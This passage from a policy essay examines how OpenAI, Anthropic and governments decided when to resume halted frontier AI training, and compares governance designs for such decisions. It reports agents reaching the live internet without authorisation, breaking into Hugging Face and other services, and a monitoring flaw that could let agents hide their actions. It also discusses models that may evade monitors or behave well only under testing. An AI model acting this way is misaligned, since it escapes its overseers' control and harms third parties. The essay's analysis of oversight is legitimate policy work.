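On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the live internet, which it was not supposed to be able to access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon reported that this wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. But in its own report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the 20 September incident.

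OpenAI wrote that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was wrong, the kind of mistake Ord and his colleagues wanted people to allow for. The monitoring was there in case the model did reach the internet, and OpenAI said it contained the incident.

The company's conditions for resuming were more specific than its public promise to wait until it was confident. It would first verify that it had closed the gap, and it would do more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. Verification could fail, but the company could meet the second condition just by doing more red-teaming, whatever the results.

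Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. These findings show that the search was serious, but they are also a reason to suspect that there are more flaws. A second search that found nothing would have been more reassuring.

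OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The resumption covered frontier reinforcement learning in general, so it presumably included the large run from August. If Condon's timing is right, the wider pause had lasted about six days. OpenAI publicly announced the end of the pause on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed.

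### Who answered the five questions

In its announcements, OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we" and does not name the people who made them, who would normally be the company's leaders. The table shows how much of each decision outsiders could see. "Inside OpenAI" means the company must have settled the question somehow, because it resumed, but did not publish its answer.

| Question | Internal model, restored by July | Large run, 28 August | Frontier training, 1 October |
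|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | In public: unauthorised actions by the model | In public: hacking by users or by the model itself | In public: agents escaping their restricted environments |
| How likely they are | Partly in public: results of the replay | Partly in public: test results for Astra | Partly in public: flaws found and fixed |
| How much evidence is enough | Inside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI | Partly in public: two checks, but no pass mark |
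| How much risk is acceptable, for what benefit | Inside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI |
| Whose consent is needed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

OpenAI was most open about the harms, but each time it concentrated on the kind of failure that had just happened or that its latest tests had revealed. A company that stops because of an accident naturally checks whether the same accident can happen again, but the next one may be different, as OpenAI found in July. None of the three decisions addressed slower harms such as unemployment, though a two-week security overhaul could not reasonably be expected to do so.

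The company published useful evidence about how likely a restarted run was to cause serious harm, but it gave no estimate of that probability and may not have had one. It also judged, at least implicitly, how much risk was acceptable. When it restored the internal model, it accepted a monitor that missed some misbehaviour because the misses seemed minor. In September it wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. People outside the company can't tell how small the risk had to be, or whether that threshold would change if the model were more useful.

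Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to any of the restarts. In August the company told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, but an official described this to Axios as voluntary. Telling officials about a delay is also different from asking their permission to end it. The events of July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, weaken the argument that a company needs no permission for research on its own computers. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of them had agreed to take part in its research.

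### A condition that refers to itself

The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halting development of a model at the Critical level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Critics have pointed out that this is circular, because development can resume when the safeguards meet the standard for resuming. OpenAI had not published that standard. Even if the board's committee reviewed the decision and everyone followed the procedure, outsiders might still not learn what the safeguards had to achieve.

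OpenAI later said the safeguards are meant to stop malicious users from getting serious hacking help, and to quickly detect and contain a model that acts without authorisation. This makes the condition more specific, but it doesn't set a standard for how well the safeguards must work. A monitor that catches 90% of unauthorised actions serves the same purpose as one that catches 99.9%.

Other AI companies have the same problem as OpenAI. They have described in some detail which abilities should make them stop or add protection, but have hardly ever said what must be true before they continue. The main exception is protecting a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, from theft. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for this, which some companies use in their own rules. This kind of standard is easier to write because people have long protected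 secrets from thieves and spies.

There are some good arguments for OpenAI's vagueness. A detailed account of the controls could help an attacker, but a company can publish the result it requires without revealing how it achieves that result. It could announce, for instance, that training will resume only after an outside team has spent a month trying to get an agent out of its environment and failed. Nobody had built safeguards for a model like Astra before, so a standard written a year earlier might have required the wrong things. But a company that found its test inadequate could change the standard in public and give its reasons.

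Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August, while its largest run was on hold. The old rules had missed something, since the danger had come from testing and training rather than from customers. But when the company that wants to resume is also rewriting the conditions for resuming, outsiders need to see both versions to tell whether it has met the conditions or lowered them. A company can also drop a promise to pause altogether, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them.

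On 28 September, during the third halt, OpenAI partly accepted the criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI offered early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework. It called full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". Frontier training resumed three days later, so the framework can hardly have been the standard for that restart.

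### Fixes that outsiders had not checked

Even with a published standard, the public would have to take OpenAI's word that it had met the standard unless someone else could check. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol why checking is difficult. As developers keep training a model against a monitor, the model may learn to behave well or just to evade the monitor. METR wrote that outsiders can't tell which through the usual pre-release testing of a finished model, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

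OpenAI gave METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, some access for a pilot review earlier in 2026. On 22 October, the day before OpenAI disclosed that training had resumed, the two organisations announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

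The pilot review shows why OpenAI's own assurance isn't enough. OpenAI had good reason to look for holes in its monitoring, yet outsiders still found new ones. The reviewers could report only that OpenAI said it had made the fixes, whereas the regulator that cleared the 737 MAX to fly had its own staff check Boeing's changes. The fixes may still have been good, and OpenAI deserves credit for letting in people who might embarrass it. The review was also not an inspection of the October restart.

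### The company's case

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of how it handled the halts. No law forced it to stop its training, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have done something cheaper. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and the monitoring continues after training resumes. Experts told Fortune in August that the computing for its investigation of the Hugging Face hack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

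It also resumed in stages, so it could learn from small runs before risking a large one. It stopped again when the September incident showed that its safety case was wrong. An organisation that can admit such a mistake within days is safer than one that defends its earlier decision for months. Afterwards it disclosed a good deal, including numbers that made its older model look bad.

The disclosures came too late for anyone else to influence the restarts. The public learned only afterwards that the internal model was back in use (on 20 July), that the large run had restarted (on 1 September) and that frontier training had resumed (on 23 October). Disclosure after a restart lets people judge a company's record and may make it more careful next time. But if a regulator or a rival had known of a serious flaw in the safeguards, a warning would have needed to come before the restart to be useful.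 In August, as Forlini noted, the missing details of the hack also made it hard for outsiders to judge the new protocols.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June the US government took a much cruder approach, telling Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the government cited national security, and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had cut off all customers from both models, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

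The order was a directive under export control law, which governs which foreigners may receive sensitive goods and technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the American use of such controls against frontier AI. The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

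The government's decision is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. The authority behind it was clear, at least for Americans, because the Commerce Department answers to an elected president. Foreign customers lost access without having any say. But citing "national security" left unclear which harm officials feared most, how likely they thought it was and what evidence they had. Nationality is also a poor guide to risk if the fear is misuse, since an American criminal can use a model to hack a hospital as easily as a foreign criminal can.

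National security is also too broad a reason to make a good condition for ending a halt. OpenAI could work towards closing a gap in its network, but no company can run a test to show that national security no longer requires an order. Anthropic had to persuade the government to withdraw or narrow the order. The order did not cover Americans, so Anthropic could also have restored their access by itself once it had a reliable way to check nationality. That would have let many people back in without anyone learning whether the models were safe. Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider such checks.

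What ended the suspension is harder to establish than what began it, so the suspension is a better example of how quickly a government can impose a halt than of how a government should lift one. The order had taken effect for every customer by the time Anthropic announced it. A government could probably stop a training run at an American company almost as fast. Deciding when to let the run continue would take expertise that the Commerce Department didn't need to order the suspension by letter.

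### From one company to every developer

OpenAI's managers controlled its computers, so they could stop its training and know when it had stopped. In a worldwide halt, each government and company would need to know what the others were doing. A developer that restarted and told the others 22 days later would have gained three weeks on them, and a rival that suspected this might restart first. The others would want notice before a restart and inspectors with the access METR says is necessary. In August, Jakub Pachocki called for tools to coordinate such a slowdown between companies and countries, and in November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits.

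Waiting would also have different consequences in a worldwide halt. While OpenAI was paused, its competitors could keep training, so the company risked falling behind but the world lost little. In a worldwide halt, no complying developer would fall behind another, which removes one reason to hurry. But no competitor could produce the new medicines in the meantime, so a long halt would harm patients more. The OpenAI pauses were too short to test how a government would respond to the resulting pressure to resume after two or three years.

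OpenAI's halts were short because the company ended them with engineering work that took days or weeks, such as better isolation and more monitoring. If governments halted training because nobody can tell what a model intends, restarting would require a scientific discovery, and no one could promise a date for it. OpenAI's experience offers little guidance on that kind of halt because the company resumed while the problem was still unsolved, relying on barriers and monitors to limit the damage if a model misbehaved.

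The absence of a known disaster since October is weak evidence that OpenAI was right to resume, for the same reason that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that CERN's safety review was sound. The incident of 20 September is more informative, and suggests that the requirements for the August restart were too weak or that the company had not fully met them. OpenAI could respond by stopping again at once, and it expects to have to do so in future. Under a treaty, a second halt might require dozens of governments to agree, and the run could be finished before they did. They could avoid this delay by listing in advance the kinds of incident that would stop training automatically.

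## Ways to divide the decision between experts and governments

Governments might agree in advance which incidents would stop training because they expect to find it hard to stop a valuable run when the time comes. A halt may also be hard to maintain, since a government may sincerely promise to wait until the evidence is good enough, then find reasons to resume early. One solution is to let people who don't have to win elections decide when to resume.

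### The case for delegating

Economists developed this argument for interest rates. A government that has promised low inflation can often get a burst of growth before an election by cutting rates, but prices then rise faster. Businesses know this, so they don't believe the promise and raise their prices anyway. Many countries have therefore handed the decision to an independent central bank.

An agency whose members serve long, fixed terms might be more believable than a government when it promises to keep AI training stopped. Suppose a government stops training after a frightening accident and promises to keep it stopped until developers can reliably detect sabotage by their models. A year later nobody can, but resuming looks attractive because memories have faded, a rival country is catching up and an election is near. If developers expect the government to give way, they will keep their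 computers ready and spend more on lobbying than on detecting sabotage, so the promise does less good even before the government breaks it.

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini model a policy's result as depending on the decision-maker's ability and effort, plus luck. In the model, politicians need a result just good enough to get re-elected, while bureaucrats gain from any improvement because they want other professionals to think highly of their ability. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats are the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when nobody is sure how able the decision-maker is. They find no general answer for tasks that mainly shift money between groups, but they expect politicians to want to keep those tasks.

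Judging whether a training run is safe takes rare skill, which favours giving the decision to bureaucrats. But the model assumes that other professionals will find out which bureaucrats did well. An agency that approves a run with a 1% chance of catastrophe will look right 99 times out of 100. And if its staff expect their next jobs to be at AI companies, the professionals they want to impress may be the ones who want training to resume.

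Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is more concerned with whether unelected officials have the right to decide. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argues that legislators should insulate an agency from daily politics only if they can state its goal clearly and monitor whether it is meeting that goal. It should also work in an area where the public's preferences are fairly stable, elected governments have trouble keeping their commitments, and experts are confident that the agency's tools will work. The agency shouldn't have to make large choices about who gains and who loses.

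A restart decision easily passes the test about commitments, but it fails most of the others. A legislature could tell an agency to keep the chance of catastrophe below 0.7%, but it couldn't monitor the result as it monitors inflation. Poll results on AI vary with small changes in the question, so nobody knows how stable the public's preferences are. The tools are also unproven. And if the benefits of training go first to rich countries while everyone bears the danger, the agency would be making the kind of choice that Tucker wants to leave to elected politicians.

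Some parts of the decision fit Tucker's tests for delegation much better. Legislators can state that an agent in training must not be able to reach the internet, inspectors can check this, and hardly anyone loses if this is done correctly. The tests therefore support delegating those parts, but how to connect them to the rest of the decision remains an open question.

### Five designs

The main possibilities differ in who has the last word and in what experts and politicians give each other.

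| Design | Experts | Politicians | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts advise | Estimate the risks and benefits | Decide whether to resume | A report |
| Criteria set in advance | Certify whether a developer meets the criteria | Write the criteria before they know the result | The criteria, then a certificate |
| Both must agree | Approve or refuse on safety | Approve or refuse on other grounds | A safety finding, then a vote |
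| Experts decide unless overruled | Decide whether to resume | Set the goal and overrule in exceptional cases | A goal, then a decision with reasons |
| Fixed waiting period | Make no safety finding | Choose the length | A date |

### Advice: the pause on virus research

Most governments would start with the first design, because it takes no power away from them. The United States used it for gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, often to learn which mutations would make a natural strain more dangerous. In 2011, two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, dozens of staff at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom.

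On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, how to judge such research. NIH also paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to study the risks and benefits. The study, more than 1,000 pages long, mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones because data on laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate the absolute risk confidently.

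The board's May 2016 report found that only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments carried risks large enough to need extra oversight, and that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks. It didn't say whether gain-of-function research was safe, but proposed that officials review each worrying project before funding it.

In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House science office announced that an agency could lift the pause once it had adopted a suitable review process. The health department adopted one on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that day, 38 months after it began. Lifting the pause therefore required a review committee to exist, but did not require anyone to find that the research had become safer.

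This was a sensible way to end a halt that covered experiments with very different risks. An AI panel could likewise advise a government to replace a general halt with a review of each run. But the secrecy of the new process was a serious weakness. The department withheld the reviewers' names and reasoning, even though one criterion was that a project be ethically justifiable, a question the public might want to follow. In 2019, *Science* reported that the department had approved new work by the laboratories that had altered the bird flu virus. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the government was funding dangerous experiments without explaining why. NIH was also in an awkward position because it funded the research, commissioned the risk study and announced the restart.

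The restart didn't last, either. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a new policy. His definition covered many more microbes than the three kinds of virus in the 2014 pause. No new expert study preceded the order, which came a day before a stricter Biden administration policy was due to take effect. The main change since 2017 was the COVID-19 pandemic, which the Trump administration blamed on a laboratory leak in China, though that explanation is disputed. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the new policy.

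A new president is entitled to accept less risk than the last one, but under this design the experts' report binds nobody, so each president can stop or restart the work for good reasons or bad ones. An AI developer couldn't plan a two-year training run around such a decision, and people who feared the run couldn't rely on a halt lasting beyond the next election.

### Criteria set in advance

Politicians can make a halt more predictable by writing the condition for ending it before anyone knows whether developers will meet that condition. Experts then check whether developers have met it, as Japan's nuclear regulator did for the country's reactors. This design best fits Tucker's tests, because politicians choose the acceptable risk and experts have a goal that others can monitor.

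When a legislature bans an activity until an agency finds that a condition has been met, a temporary halt can become permanent. In 1976, California's legislature banned new nuclear power plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a working technology for permanently disposing of highly radioactive waste. The commission concluded in 1978 that the government had not approved one. In 2025 the country still had no permanent site for that waste, so the ban was still in force, which opponents of nuclear power may well have considered a success.

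Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would lift a halt if humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. That is a good statement of the goal, but no inspector could certify that it had been met. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" to prevent training runs that exceed "agreed safety thresholds", but governments would still have to agree on those thresholds.

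Limits on computing power are much easier to check, so the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, tried to find simple rules that would slow progress before anyone could measure the risk itself. The first of four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. For instance, companies could have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. The pause would last until the government had rules under which training could resume, just as the pause on the virus research lasted until a procedure was ready.

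Under the second option, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so they would have little reason to use that share to get ahead of competitors, and auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really safety research.

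Once governments are ready for it, the group prefers a limit on the risk itself, with independent assessors judging each company's safety case. For example, a company might have to keep the risk that it causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe below 1% per month. At 1% a month, the risk over a year is about 11%, around 16 times the 0.7% in the earlier example. The group meant the 1% figure only as an illustration, but legislators should look at the total risk as well as the monthly limit. Lifland and colleagues also warn that this option is more vulnerable than the others to a malicious or incompetent government, because assessing risk is subjective.

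Amodei's proposals come close to this design, although he rejects a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes pacing as giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But Amodei wants the government to block new models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Each blocked model would need its own restart decision.

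In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part commentary on the November essay, explains that Amodei now prefers limits on ability because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a limit on computing only slows it down. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. In June, the government suspended two of Anthropic's models by letter.

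If Congress left the agency to write these limits, the agency would also be choosing how much risk the public should bear.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, leaves even more undecided. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but passing each one would require proof of sufficient safeguards. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They do say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed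 human intelligence, so they seem to accept that they shouldn't choose the number themselves.

### Two approvals

The Statement on Superintelligence requires agreement from both experts and the public. This protects against a mistaken approval by either, but causes more needless delay. As an invented example, suppose an expert panel would wrongly approve 10% of unsafe restarts and wrongly refuse 20% of safe ones, and a legislature would make mistakes at the same rates for unrelated reasons. If both must approve, only 1% of unsafe restarts go ahead, but 36% of safe ones are refused. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong restart is far worse than a wrong delay.

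The calculation assumes that the legislature decides independently. If its members follow the panel, the error rates stay at 10% and 20%, and the second approval adds nothing. The panel might also be less careful because it expects the legislature to catch its mistakes. In Japan, the regulator pointed to local consent, while the government and the governor pointed to the regulator. To avoid this, each body should have to answer a different question in public, with the panel reporting first.

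The most detailed plan for a prohibition would need agreement between governments too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

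Scher and colleagues leave the exact terms for ending the prohibition open, but suggest conditions that governments might choose. Researchers would have spent years solving problems in controlling AI, and would agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Protection against misuse would be strong, and a cautious project under international monitoring would develop the technology. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Experts could say whether the first conditions hold, but the leaders would decide which of the others to add and whether countries had made enough progress on them.

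The halt could last for decades, which seems much longer than any agreement between the United States and China can be relied on to hold. The plan acknowledges that leaders may come to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. A government that thought its rival was cheating might not wait for a scientific consensus.

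A treaty could instead give the final decision to a council of experts, but governments might refuse to sign it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives two reasons. A government might care more about unemployment than the council does, and less about AI escaping human control. Or governments might agree with the council about the likelihood of harm but be more willing to take the risk. Better forecasts would not resolve either disagreement. Finke suggests that the council could judge narrower matters, such as whether researchers have solved a list of technical problems that governments chose beforehand. That would be certification again, and governments might have chosen the wrong problems.

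### An agency that politicians can overrule

Experts can also make the decision themselves, under politicians who can overrule them. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. A 1998 law lets the Treasury give the Bank orders about interest rates, but only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Such an order expires after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power, probably because using it would embarrass the government and frighten investors.

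An AI agency could work in a similar way, with the legislature setting a limit on risk and the agency deciding whether each run may resume. To overrule the agency, the government would have to publish its reasons and win a vote within a few weeks. These conditions would stop ministers from treating the agency's decisions as advice they could reject with a phone call. The government would still need some power to overrule the agency, because otherwise unelected officials would be choosing how much danger everyone else should accept.

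A legislature could need more votes to overrule the agency in one direction than in the other. A simple majority might be enough to prolong a halt that the agency wants to lift, while lifting one against its advice might take two-thirds. This makes sense if a wrong restart would be worse and harder to reverse than a wrongly prolonged halt. An argument for the opposite rule is that the agency may already be too cautious, because officials are blamed for a disaster they permitted but hardly ever for patients who died waiting for a medicine. The legislature could partly correct for this by making the agency publish an estimate of what would be lost with each extra year of delay.

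In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever tests find a sufficiently dangerous ability in one company's model, other companies should also pause work on similar models until "certain safety thresholds are reached". They described four versions of this scheme, each with a different decision-maker.

| Version | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer for itself |
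| An agreement among developers | The developers together |
| A shared auditor | The auditor |
| A legal requirement | A regulator, on the auditor's recommendation |

OpenAI's halts of 2026 were of the first kind, except that its competitors did not pause with it. Alaga and Schuett liked this version least, because nobody enforces it. They thought a joint decision by competing developers might break competition law. They found the shared auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be best for society and what companies might accept. But a private auditor would hold a power that Tucker would give even a public agency only under strict conditions. Alaga and Schuett noted that developers might not trust a single auditor with so much discretion, and that if there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

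Their most useful idea is that restarting may require a higher standard than the one that triggered the pause. A model that failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set before work resumed. Otherwise a developer could adjust the model until it barely passed the tests it had failed, without fixing the underlying problem.

### A waiting period without a safety finding

A government that can't get a trustworthy safety finding could instead make developers wait a fixed period, such as 90 days. Anyone can check whether the period has ended, and no panel has to claim to know more about safety than it does.

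Amodei proposes a legally required wait as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better ones. According to Parekh, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day version, during which safety and security staff may still use the model. The delay gives these staff a chance to find faults before the model can pass them on to its successor. It applies to only one use of a finished model, so developers can keep training other models.

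Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer delay. In their third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and postpone the time when a model is capable enough to sabotage research and shape its successor to suit its own goals.

The time a halt provides helps only if somebody uses it. Nine months of testing could reveal a lot, but a model that behaves well for two weeks because it recognises the tests may do so for nine months. Finke adds that if developers are confident the halt will not be renewed, they can spend the time preparing to train faster when it ends. Everyone who wants to influence the decision also knows from the end date when to apply pressure.

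Anthropic's delayed run combines a date with a condition. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident or credible fear of one caused the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the run is planned to start in January instead of November, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The fixed minimum improves on OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic can't start after a week without visibly breaking its word. But once January comes, Anthropic alone will judge whether it has made enough progress, as OpenAI did.

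Finke recommends a treaty that begins with a halt of fixed length, to gain time for a better rule. Governments would create a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions under which AI development could safely proceed afterwards. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the quickest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long, so other countries would have some time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

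None of the eight international weapons and environmental agreements Finke examined specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly explain how one country can leave. Governments negotiating an AI halt would therefore have little to copy when setting the conditions for ending it.

### Developers and the pace of development

The designs so far give companies no formal say over the decision, but companies have written several of the best-known proposals. Karpf (2026) objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. He argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

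Karpf's best argument is about outside evaluators. Amodei wants them to work inside AI companies with an employee's access, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that resists. Without that power, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, he expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking.

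Karpf is right that a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. Such access can still be useful. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during a voluntary review, but they had no power to delay the restart until someone had confirmed the fixes.

By November, Amodei had moved some way towards his critics. He warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He asked Congress to make outside testing compulsory and to give the government the power to stop a company's internal training as well as its releases. This answers Karpf's point about force but not his point about salaries, which also applies to government inspectors. A law could help by requiring good pay for inspectors and a wait of a year or two before they join a company they had inspected.

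Some people distrust the proposed evaluators as much as they distrust the companies. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that sceptics consider METR too close to Anthropic to judge its competitors. Officials in the Trump administration, including its AI adviser David Sacks, have described the push for oversight as an attempt by leading companies to write rules that suit them. A slowdown could also preserve those companies' lead.

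The suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about the risk, because Anthropic could gain from a waiting period that is still a good idea. The conflict of interest is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose how long the waiting period lasts.

### Governments in a race

Politicians have a conflict of interest too. President Trump has refused to slow down because the United States is ahead of China, and a president who thinks this way would probably lift a halt as soon as the lead looked threatened. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The pressure to resume would grow each month, whether or not the models had become safer.

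Lifland and colleagues answer the fear of losing to China by arguing that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and sometimes steal American methods. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports to China to address the same fear. If the United States is six to twelve months ahead, as he believes, his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up at most half of the lead, and probably much less, because other work would continue. These arguments support a short delay better than a halt of several years, which would require a country's rivals to stop as well.

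Lawmakers could also make a hasty restart harder by dividing power between the federal and state governments. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. A president who relaxed the federal rules could not unilaterally cancel California's stricter ones. But a company might move its training to a state with looser rules, and a single cautious state could hold up a restart that most of the country wanted.

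A law could use both experts and politicians, since independent experts are the usual protection against hasty politicians, and elected politicians against experts with ties to industry. For instance, it could start with a one-year halt, during which the legislature sets a limit on risk and an agency writes the tests. After that, the agency would certify each run, and lifting the halt without a certificate would require a public vote.

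Such a law would also have to specify what happens if the year ends and the legislature has set no limit, which is quite likely. Whether the default is to resume training or to continue the halt, those who prefer that outcome can get it by keeping the legislature from agreeing on a limit. The legislature should choose the default when it imposes the halt, since afterwards one side will always prefer to let the deadline pass.
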